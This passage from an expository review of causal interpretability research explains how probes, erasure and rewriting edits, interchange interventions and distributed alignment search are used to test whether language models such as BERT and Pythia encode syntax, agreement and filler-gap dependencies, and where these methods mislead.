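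To solve this, they set a random share of the probe's inputs to zero at each training step, a technique called dropout. The probe can't rely on any single copy, so it learns to use all of them, and edits based on the probe change them all. With these probes, the depth edits that had failed on the original BERT had clear effects. The edits also affected the question-answering model, most strongly on sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Training the probes for longer also helped, so redundancy may not fully explain the earlier failure.

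Tucker and colleagues then supplied the correct tree for sentences such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", where only the verb shows which noun is meant. The question-answering model's answers improved. This experiment is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation but omits her check that other properties stay the same.

Two versions of BERT were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Even with dropout probes, no edit in the main test shifted their predictions by more than one percentage point. One of them scored 99% on a test designed to expose shortcuts, so a high score on such a test doesn't guarantee that these methods will find that a model uses syntax. The null result doesn't prove that the models don't use syntax, however, since even dropout probes may miss some encodings.

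### Completeness and selectivity

An edit that changes every copy of a feature will probably change other things too. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a more powerful intervention may transform the feature more completely but may also do more unintended damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the output to the feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that such damage to correlated properties might account for most of the effect of erasure.

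Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They objected that earlier critiques covered only linear erasure, and tested whether a model could learn to use the remaining information after more training, not whether it already did. They tested BERT on sentences like "The boy with the keys … the door". The edit targets the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and should leave the number of "keys" unchanged. They used separate "validation" probes, trained on different sentences, to measure the number of both nouns before and after the edit.

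**Completeness** measures how close the probe's prediction comes to the intended one. If an edit to "plural" leads the probe to give "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. For erasure the target is 50%, and the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a probe that still gives 90% yields a completeness of only 0.2. **Selectivity** measures how little the prediction for "keys" changes, with 1 meaning no change. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for something else, the gap between real and control tasks.) The overall reliability R combines completeness C and selectivity S:

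R = 2CS / (C + S)

Doing nothing at all would be perfectly selective, but its completeness would be close to zero, and so would its reliability. These are the scores for BERT's final layer, at each method's best setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear rewriting | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient rewriting | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
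| AutoAttack | Gradient rewriting | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient rewriting | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Null-space projection | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Like counterfactual embeddings, the gradient methods adjust a state until a non-linear probe predicts the new value, but they limit how much each number in the state can change. They were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer. A linear edit that fails in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature there.

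More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more. BERT chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time before editing, and AlterRep reversed nearly all of those correct choices. But after the final layer, only the conversion to word scores remains, so changing grammatical number there is close to changing the answer directly. This result is therefore better evidence about the editing methods than about BERT's grammar.

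The selectivity score covers only one other property, the number of the second noun, so a highly selective edit might still disturb information about the syntax tree or the meaning. The usual doubts about probes also apply to the validation probes, which were not trained on erased states.

### States the model never produces

Canby and colleagues think this last point explains why erasure scored so badly. AlterRep used the same probes as null-space projection and differed only in trying to switch the subject's number instead of removing it. A state with the switched number corresponds to a real sentence, the one with "boys" in place of "boy". No English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so an erased state corresponds to no input, and neither the validation probes nor BERT's later layers have learned to process it. Nouns like "sheep" are a partial exception because their form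 doesn't show their number. A state that left number open might resemble theirs, but the study didn't test this.

Rewriting can also push a state beyond its normal range. With α at 5, Hao and Linzen's edit moves a state to the opposite side, at four times its original distance, and AlterRep's main setting also multiplies distances by four. Both studies found similar patterns at other settings. Very large edits aren't always necessary, since Canby and colleagues got AlterRep's best score in the final layer with a multiplier of 0.1. Tucker and colleagues found that their improvement in question answering shrank when they combined the highest dropout with the strongest edits, and they suspected that this combination had produced states unlike any the model normally computes. One way to stay closer to normal states is to take the replacement from another sentence that the model has processed.

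## Matching a network to a grammatical algorithm

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the model on two inputs, a base such as "The keys to the cabinet" and a source such as "The key to the cabinet". They copy a hidden state, or part of one, from the source into the same position in the base, then let the model finish its computation. If the copied part carries the subject's number, the model should now give "rusts" a higher probability than "rust".

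Researchers can also use such swaps to test how a model chooses the verb form. They write down an algorithm for the task and check whether swaps inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means a simpler description that leaves out most of the calculations but correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

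### An algorithm with one inner variable

A minimal algorithm for agreement has two steps:

N = the number of the subject

V = the verb form that goes with N

For "The keys to the cabinet", N is plural and V is "rust". If we overwrite N with its value from "The key to the cabinet", the second step gives "rusts". The algorithm also predicts that taking N from "The dogs near the door" should leave "rust" unchanged, because both subjects are plural.

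Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm (for "low-level" and "high-level"). The letter i stands for an intervention on the network, and ω(i) for the matching intervention on the algorithm. Run gives all the values that result, and τ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables. For the equation to hold, swapping part of a hidden state, running the network and translating the result must give the same values as changing N directly and running the algorithm. In the example, both procedures should give N singular and V "rusts". The equation has to hold for every intervention in a chosen set. That set includes doing nothing, so the network and the algorithm must also match on ordinary sentences.

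The translation depends on an alignment map, which specifies the part of the network's state that stands for N. Networks rarely store a variable neatly in individual entries of a hidden state, so Geiger, Harding and Icard let researchers first describe the state in new coordinates, using an invertible function so that no information is lost, and then assign those coordinates to variables.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of shapes and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". The natural algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. An earlier team led by Geiger trained a small network on this task and found no sets of individual units that represented the two intermediate results. When they rotated the space of hidden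 states, they found representations of both results.

### Swapping one coordinate

For a property with two values, such as grammatical number, the alignment map can be a single direction a, scaled to length 1. If b is the base's hidden state and s is the source's, the swap produces

b′ = b + ((s · a) − (b · a)) a

Suppose the base b is (2, 1), the source s is (0, 3) and the direction a is (0.6, 0.8). Then b · a is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and s · a is 0 + 2.4 = 2.4. The source lies 0.4 further along a, so the swap adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base and gives (2.24, 1.32). This new state has the source's value of 2.4 along a and keeps the base's value of −1 along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

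Hao and Linzen's edits could push a state well beyond its usual range. A swap can't do that along direction a, because the new value comes from a real sentence, but it can still combine values that never occur together.

Geiger and others introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 as a way to find a. In its one-dimensional form, DAS starts from a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs of sentences, and adjusts a to minimise

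−Σ log p′(y_s | b, s)

Here y_s is the word that fits the source, and p′ is the model's probability after the swap. The model's own weights stay fixed. DAS optimises the swap's effect on the model's output, which a probe's training doesn't use.

### Two ways to score a swap

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If researchers make 200 swaps and the network produces the predicted verb form after 184 of them, the accuracy is 92%. With two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%.

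This score ignores how far the probabilities move. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use the log odds-ratio instead:

log [ (p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b)) × (p′(y_s | b, s) / p′(y_b | b, s)) ]

The first fraction is the odds of the base's word against the source's before the swap, and the second is the odds of the source's word against the base's afterwards. Take the base "The author near the senators" and the source "The authors near the senators". Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.3 and 0.15 after it. The odds in favour of "is" fall from 6 to 2, a factor of 3, so the score is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This swap would count as a failure under interchange-intervention accuracy, because "is" is still the more probable word. If the probabilities after the swap were 0.2 for "is" and 0.4 for "are", the factor would be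 12 and the score about 2.5. A score of zero means the swap had no effect on the odds.

### Effective directions and arbitrary answers

CausalGym is a benchmark of 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from an existing set of English grammar tests. Each task uses pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which changes what the next word should be. Both sentences are grammatical, whereas BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a direction for the feature in the activations of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each task, they used 400 examples to find directions and 100 others to test them. They did this at every layer and at several positions in the sentence, then took the best position's score at each layer and averaged these scores across layers.

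They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to measure how much of the effect a method could produce by itself. In the control version of a task about pronouns, the swap should make the model say "dog" where the right answer was "he" and "give" where it was "she". A model trained on English has no reason to contain a mechanism for this. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. These are the average scores for the model with one billion parameters:

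| Method | How it finds the direction | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Maximises the effect of the swap | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | Predicts the label from the state | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one class's average state from the other's | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | Sorts the states into two clusters, without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Principal component analysis | Finds where the states vary most, without labels | 2.07 | 1.78 |
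| Linear discriminant analysis | Adjusts the difference in means for spread within classes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | Draws it at random | 0.03 | 0.04 |

DAS had by far the largest effect. A log odds-ratio of 10.74 corresponds to changing the odds by a factor of about 46,000, against about 39 for the probe. But most of this advantage disappeared in the comparison with arbitrary answers. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model from 160 million parameters up, although Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probes for those models. From 1.4 billion parameters up, the simple difference in means was more selective than DAS too. (The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its swaps sometimes moved "dog" and "give" the wrong way.)

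DAS also found effects in the one-billion-parameter model before training, when its weights were random and it couldn't have learned any English grammar. A large effect can therefore show that a model follows the algorithm only if it is larger than the effect the same method achieves with arbitrary answers or an untrained network.

The location of the effects may be more trustworthy than their size, because DAS and the probe largely agreed on which positions mattered at each layer. One task used sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where "No" allows the next word to be "any". In the trained model, the information about negation moved from "No" to "that" in the early layers, then to "has", and finally to "landed". Early in training, the model moved the information more directly, and it added the intermediate stops later. An algorithm with a single variable for negation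 leaves out this route. A causal abstraction is allowed to omit steps, so a good match reveals little about how the network carries out each step.

The choice of sentences also limits the conclusion. In "The author near the senators", as in Hao and Linzen's sentences, the subject is also the first noun, so such sentences can't distinguish the subject algorithm from the first-noun algorithm. A better test would use a base like "Near the door the keys to the cabinet" and a source like "Near the doors the key to the cabinet". The subject algorithm predicts that the swap will change "rust" to "rusts", and the first-noun algorithm predicts that it will change "rusts" to "rust".

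### Any network and any algorithm

Arora and colleagues allowed only a single direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, as far as interchange interventions can show. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

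- **Countable inputs:** the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as sentences can.
- **No lost information:** different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
- **Reachable answers:** at every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
- **Enough room:** the network can give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
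- **Competence:** the network solves the task.

None of these conditions is far-fetched for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The fifth requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so the claim that any network matches any algorithm is too broad, although very different algorithms can give the same answers on those inputs.

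For example, an absurd algorithm for agreement could record whether a sentence has an even number of letters and whether it is "regular", meaning that it has either an even number of letters and a plural subject or an odd number and a singular subject. These two facts always determine the verb form. In a regular sentence, an even number of letters means the verb is plural and an odd number means it is singular. In an irregular sentence, the reverse is true.

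"The keys to the cabinet" has 19 letters and a plural subject, so it is odd and irregular. If we replace "odd" with the "even" from "The keys to the drawer", which has 18 letters, and keep "irregular", the algorithm outputs "rusts", although both subjects are plural. By the theorem, some alignment map makes swaps in a competent network behave exactly like this.

The proof builds such a map. Since no information is lost, each hidden state identifies the sentence that produced it, and a table could in principle list the value of any variable for each state. Sutter and colleagues give the states new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone is enough to identify the sentence. This is possible because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real numbers available as labels. One coordinate can then stand for the number of letters and another for regularity, while a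 spare one records the sentence.

Swapping one coordinate creates a combination that no sentence produces. Its parts can still be traced to their sources, so the combination determines the algorithm's output. To continue the computation, the map has to turn the combination back into a hidden state. Sutter and colleagues can choose any state not already assigned, so they choose one from which the network's remaining layers produce the algorithm's output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Small changes to that state don't change the output, so there are uncountably many such states, enough to give each combination its own.

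The map in effect computes the algorithm's answer, and the network only has to turn a suitable state into a word. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores from untrained models

They therefore tried to learn some maps. For the task with pairs of shapes, they trained a small three-layer network and compared three kinds: individual units, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from small invertible networks. With linear maps, the match to the natural algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With the non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an interchange-intervention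 accuracy of over 80%.

The second experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. It then outputs the other person. Only the two largest models had learned the task. With a non-linear map at the middle layer, the algorithm also matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because these models don't solve the task.

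Other maps were harder to learn. A third algorithm for the shapes task, which copies the first shape and computes everything else in one step, still scored only about 50% with non-linear maps. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 examples, a map fitted more than 99% of them, so the map was probably too small to fit a larger set. Geiger, Harding and Icard stress how hard it was to find maps of the kind the theorem describes. That is fair for the third algorithm, but the perfect scores on the sentences about giving show that some unwarranted matches are easy to find.

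### Allowing only linear maps

One reply is to accept only linear maps, which rules out the lookup tables in the proof. One reason for this restriction is that attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, so they can pick up a linearly encoded variable in one step. Another comes from Sutter and colleagues' experiments. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

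Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear encoding. A method that assumes linear encoding can't test that assumption, and it will miss any variable encoded in another way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model when they wrote, but they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. In BERT, Canby and colleagues found non-linear edits of grammatical number more reliable than linear ones in most layers, which is at least a reason for caution about assuming that grammatical features are encoded linearly.

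Even a linear map can learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that interchange-intervention accuracy with a linear map was higher than the model's own accuracy. In Arora and colleagues' control tasks, the swaps that made Pythia output "dog" and "give" used only one linear direction.

A linear direction can also mislead even when the model's answers are right. According to Sutter and colleagues' review, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature that the subspace seems to represent. They called this an interpretability illusion.

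A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, but a positive value would make later layers favour the plural verb. For a singular base (−1, 0), a plural source (1, 0) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the swap gives (−0.28, 0.96). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model switches to "rust".

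Yet the model doesn't use either coordinate to choose the verb in ordinary sentences. Swapping either one alone has no effect, because nothing depends on the first and the second is 0 in both sentences. DAS could still select the combined direction, because it searches for whatever changes the output. In this example, swapping both coordinates together would expose the problem, because it produces the ordinary state (1, 0) and the verb stays singular.

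Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues, also in 2024, that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than a basic flaw in the method. They added, as Jørgensen and colleagues did in 2025, that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. If a direction counts as a cause of the verb form whenever swapping it changes that form, the direction in the example is a cause. But the claim that a model uses a grammatical feature is about what determines its output when nobody intervenes, and for that claim the example is a false positive. Researchers who rely on DAS therefore need evidence that the swapped states resemble ordinary ones, or that smaller parts of the direction also have the expected effect.

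### Several algorithms for one network

Even a map free of such illusions may not single out one algorithm. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces of that network.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example based on the pairs of shapes. A system takes the four shapes and directly computes both whether the first two match and what the final answer is. It never compares the last two shapes separately. But the result for the second pair can be worked out from the final answer and the result for the first, so a suitable map matches this system to the natural algorithm, which makes both comparisons. The matching interventions are awkward, because researchers have to replace two of the system's functions at once to imitate a change in the first comparison alone.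 Many people would hesitate to say that the system really follows the natural algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues share that intuition.

The agreement algorithm has a similar ambiguity. Its variable N could be the subject's number or the number the next verb needs, and these are always the same in a correct sentence. A swap at "cabinet" in a late layer can't distinguish them. A swap at "keys" in an early layer is better evidence that N is the subject's number, and so is a swap that also affects a later pronoun.

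Errors raise the disjunction problem again. Suppose a model gives a plural verb after "The key to the cabinets" but otherwise makes the verb agree with the subject. The subject algorithm then matches the model only approximately, while an algorithm with an exception for this sentence matches it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that matches the model less accurately, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the exceptions as errors to correct.

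### Judging a map by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept what the theorem implies. They count a network as implementing an algorithm even if the map is contrived, because researchers can still use the map to control the network. But they deny that every implementation explains something. A good explanation should help predict what the network will do with untried inputs or after more training, because we hardly ever want to explain only a fixed list of its answers.

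If the natural algorithm explains how a child compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, the child should also succeed with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Similarly, a direction that represents number for subjects like "the keys to the cabinet" should still represent it, without retraining, when the subject is "the wugs" or has a relative clause.

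Contrived maps tend to fail such tests. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences about giving, it had low accuracy with names absent from its training data. There is also some evidence that good maps help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, for example when a price comparison switched to another currency.

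This standard leaves open how different the new inputs have to be. The maps that matched untrained models passed a test on new examples if the names were familiar, so a random split of the data is clearly too weak a test. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a map will generalise if it relies on parts native to how the system works, but they offer no independent way to identify those parts. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

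A failure to transfer is also ambiguous. If a direction that DAS finds with one construction doesn't work on another, it may be an artefact of the training sentences, or it may be correct for the first construction and the model may use a different mechanism for the second.

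## Whether constructions and languages share a mechanism

Filler-gap dependencies link a displaced word or phrase to a later gap. They occur in several English constructions, including embedded questions ("I know what the lion ate"), relative clauses ("the gazelle that the lion ate") and clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate"). Linguistic theories differ on the details, but in most of them, all these constructions contain the same kind of dependency.

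A model that has learned this abstraction should reuse one mechanism for all of these constructions. But a model could also pass every minimal-pair test by learning each construction separately, with nothing inside it that corresponds to "filler" in general. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by finding the mechanism a model uses for one construction and checking whether it works in another. They can also look for the same mechanism in another language, where almost all the words are different.

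### Kinds of agreement

Finlayson and colleagues studied this question for subject-verb agreement in 2021 by intervening on individual neurons in several pretrained models. They found that the models relied on similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures, but used two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the sentence's structure.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience for locating brain regions to find the units that responded most strongly to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven open models. Agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these keys") and between a pronoun like "themselves" and its antecedent recruited overlapping sets of units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also report that these units causally support the models'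 grammatical performance.

The overlap could mean that the models treat agreement as a category. But all three kinds of agreement often involve number in English, so the shared units might encode only number. The pattern also held in Chinese, which has hardly any grammatical number, and this is some evidence against that explanation. Overlap alone still doesn't establish a shared mechanism, because a model could use the same unit differently for two kinds of agreement.

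### Seven constructions with a gap

A more direct test is to take a direction that controls one construction and use it in another. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this with seven constructions. They paired sentences that contain a filler with similar sentences that don't:

| Construction | With a filler | Expected next | Without a filler | Expected next |
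|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked | full stop | I know that the man liked | him |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | full stop | I wonder if the man liked | him |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | question mark | Did the man like | him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | was | The boy and the man liked | him |
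| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | full stop | It was clear that the man liked | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | was | That the man liked | it |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | full stop | Actually, the man liked | the boy |

The verb "liked" needs an object after it unless an earlier filler already serves as its object. In that case, the sentence can end or continue with another verb.

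Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that control this expectation. They mainly studied the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and got similar results with the 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter models. In the main test, they learned a direction from six constructions and applied it to the seventh. If a direction learned without any clefts makes the model expect a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked", the model must process clefts partly in the same way as the other constructions.

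They also applied each direction to two controls, where it should have little effect. One was subject-verb agreement, with sentences like "The boy that the man liked" and "The boys that the man liked". The important words are a similar distance apart, but the sentences differ only in number. The other compared verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, as in "that boy liked" and "some man ran". A full stop can follow "ran", while "liked" needs a word like "him", so this control would show whether a direction merely favoured full stops over pronouns.

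Transfer to the held-out construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences. The design also makes some simpler explanations less likely. A direction that only detected "who" would help little with clefts and topicalization, where the filler is a phrase like "the boy". A direction that only promoted full stops wouldn't work for relative clauses, where the next word is "was".

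The direction still depended on animacy, which the usual account of gaps leaves out. Boguraev and colleagues varied whether the missing object was animate ("who the man liked") or inanimate ("what the man built"). In their regression, the estimated average log odds-ratio at the verb was about 11.2 when the training and test sentences matched in animacy, and about 6.9 when they didn't. Including the tested construction in the training sentences made a difference of only about 0.5, which wasn't statistically significant. Changing the animacy also changes the words, from "who" to "what" and from "him" to "it", so the direction may be partly specific to those words.

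Rarer constructions also tended to receive more transfer from others. In a sample of 16,622 sentences from the web, relative clauses appeared 504 times and embedded questions 308 times, but pseudo-clefts and topicalization only 6 times each. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training for a model to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it reuses mechanisms from similar, more common constructions. They also use similarity to explain the exceptions. Topicalization, for example, is rare but received little transfer, which they attribute to its having little in common with the frequent constructions. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of constructions, and they developed it partly to account for the exceptions.

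The weakest result is for sentences whose filler and gap are in different clauses, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". A general mechanism should handle these, since English speakers can link a filler to a gap several clauses away. Boguraev and colleagues applied directions learned from one-clause sentences and found clear effects up to "nurse". But the model reads from left to right, and nothing up to that word indicates that a second clause is coming. At "said", the effect dropped, and it recovered only gradually until the final verb.

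They conclude that transfer across clauses was not strong. The drop may have come from the verbs rather than the structure, because "said" can introduce a clause and the verbs in the training sentences mostly couldn't. The effect at the final verb was still clearly above chance, so the same direction seems to matter again at the gap. But the experiment doesn't show that the model carries the filler across the clause in the same form.

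### A few attention heads

A hidden state is a sum of many contributions, so two constructions could produce similar states through different attention heads. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, raised this objection to the earlier study and looked for the responsible components. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's whole output with its output on a paired sentence. This method requires no training, so it can't learn the task itself.

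Kumon and Yanaka tested the same seven constructions with a much larger vocabulary, several different fillers and several possible next words. The control was a factual sentence of similar length, in which the model had to continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France". In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads stood out for the filler-gap constructions, while the factual control showed a different pattern. The heads are 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, numbered by layer and then head, both counted from zero.

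The positions of the effects suggest that MLP blocks in the early layers process the filler, the three heads move information about it to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn that information into a prediction. Patching 20 sentences from real web text pointed to the same heads. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, also used a small shared set of heads across the constructions.

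The shared mechanism took longer to develop for rare constructions. Kumon and Yanaka patched Pythia 1B at several points in training. For embedded questions, the effects on the residual stream came close to their final size by step 4,000 of 143,000. For pseudo-clefts, they were still below their final size at step 10,000. This fits the suggestion that the model first develops a mechanism for frequent constructions and later uses it for rarer ones, although it could also have developed a separate route through the same heads for pseudo-clefts.

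Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching within each construction and then compared which components mattered. A head that matters for both questions and clefts could still carry different information in each. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to test whether one direction had the same effect in different constructions, which is closer to testing for shared content. Because the methods test slightly different things, the two studies are more convincing together than either would be alone.

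### "Any" and "ever"

Kumon and Yanaka also looked for a shared mechanism behind "any" and "ever". These words, which linguists call negative polarity items, are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No student has eaten any cake" is fine, but "The student has eaten any cake" isn't. Questions, superlatives and clauses with "if" or "only" can also provide a suitable context.

The researchers compared eight of these contexts and found no common mechanism. With "no", some of the important attention outputs were in earlier layers than in the other contexts. With conditionals and superlatives, other components had the largest effects. Jumelet and others had concluded in 2021 that a two-layer LSTM used one rule for all such contexts, based on the inferences they allow. For example, if no student ate cake, then no student ate chocolate cake.

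The newer result doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn human grammar. The linguist William Ladusaw proposed that inference rule in 1979, and later linguists pointed out that "any" also appears in questions and other contexts that don't allow the inference. They argued that different items need different kinds of context. If people don't use a single rule either, a model with several mechanisms could be closer to them than a model with one.

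The contrast with gaps is also less sharp than it first appears. To check that the three heads affect grammatical choices, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on BLiMP. Stronger outputs generally improved accuracy on the filler-gap pairs, unless it was already near its maximum. Accuracy also improved on types of gap they hadn't used to find the heads, such as missing subjects.

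But the same change improved accuracy on negative polarity items, quantifiers and binding (which noun a word like "himself" refers to). It improved subject-verb agreement only when a phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical dependencies in general. The heads might instead do something less grammatical, such as fetching information from relevant earlier words, and in either case they would not be a dedicated mechanism for gaps.

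### When DAS learns the vocabulary

Kumon and Yanaka then trained DAS on their own sentences, built from one set of words and templates, and tested it both on new sentences from the same set and on sentences with entirely different vocabulary and templates. Activation patching gave consistent results in both tests, but DAS did not generalise to the new vocabulary, so the direction it learned probably reflected features of the training sentences rather than the dependency.

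DAS could also mislead researchers about which layers matter. When Kumon and Yanaka applied it to the combined output of the attention heads in a layer, they measured smaller effects than with patching, especially in the early and middle layers, even on familiar words. Researchers who relied on DAS alone might have concluded that later layers contribute more than they do. Applying DAS within individual heads gave results closer to those from patching, though it still somewhat overestimated the contribution of the later layers.

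This weakens the earlier study, which used a limited vocabulary and often the same next word in training and testing. The exact strength of transfer between two constructions may depend on the words they share, and so may the ranking of constructions by how much they transfer to others or benefit from transfer. The finding that filler-gap constructions share something is more secure, because the controls also shared much of their vocabulary with the training sentences but showed little transfer, and a method with no training found heads common to these constructions in several models. It is still uncertain whether those heads carry one abstract signal ("there is a filler") or several related signals tied to particular words.

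### Gaps after "and"

If constructions share a mechanism for gaps, something must also block it in the places where English doesn't allow a gap, which linguists call islands. One kind of island occurs when "and" joins two phrases and the gap is in only one of them, as in "I know what she hates art and loves". Yet people usually accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which seems to have the same structure.

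Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, took human ratings of such sentences from an earlier study, in which about twenty people rated each pair of joined phrases on a scale from 1 to 7. They compared the ratings for 33 pairs with the expectations of 25 language models. Their measure uses surprisal, S, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so an unexpected word has a high surprisal:

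[S(object | what) − S(object | that)] − [S(gap | what) − S(gap | that)]

"Object" is a continuation that supplies the object, such as "it", and "gap" is one that leaves the object out, such as a full stop. Suppose that after "looked down and saw", the surprisal of "it" is 8 with "what" and 3 with "that", while the surprisal of a full stop is 2 with "what" and 7 with "that". The score is (8 − 3) − (2 − 7) = 10. If "what" hardly changed either surprisal, the score would be close to zero.

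The correlations between the models' scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The models resemble people in treating the restriction as a matter of degree, and their scores agree fairly well with human ratings about which sentences are better. The models had no explicit instruction about islands, but they were trained on much more language than a child hears.

Boguraev and Mahowald tested whether three small models (GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B) process these sentences through the ordinary filler-gap mechanism. They used DAS to find directions in simple embedded questions such as "I saw what she got", then applied those directions to sentences with "and". The directions worked best in sentences where the model already predicted a gap, and had less effect the more the model treated the sentence as an island.

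Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use the ordinary mechanism and block it to different degrees. The successes support the first half of this conclusion, because the simple-question directions would have had little effect if joined phrases used a separate mechanism. The weak effects in islands are harder to interpret. If a sentence with "what" doesn't make the model predict a gap, copying part of the model's state from that sentence into another shouldn't make it predict one there, whatever the reason the first prediction is missing.

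Boguraev and Mahowald therefore looked for the blocking itself. They trained DAS to copy a direction from acceptable sentences, such as "I saw what she looked down and saw", into unacceptable ones, such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won", so that the model would expect a gap in both. The directions worked on phrases held out from training. A phrase's position along a direction also tended to match how strongly the model expected a gap after it, even for intermediate cases. They compare this to a drawbridge that can be partly open.

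The direction may partly reflect the kinds of verb involved, since acceptable sentences tend to begin with verbs like "go" or "look", which don't need an object. It already had some effect at the first verb, before the model had processed the words after "and". A simple classifier given only fixed word vectors for the first phrase correctly sorted all 16 of the most and least acceptable phrases. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule out such surface cues.

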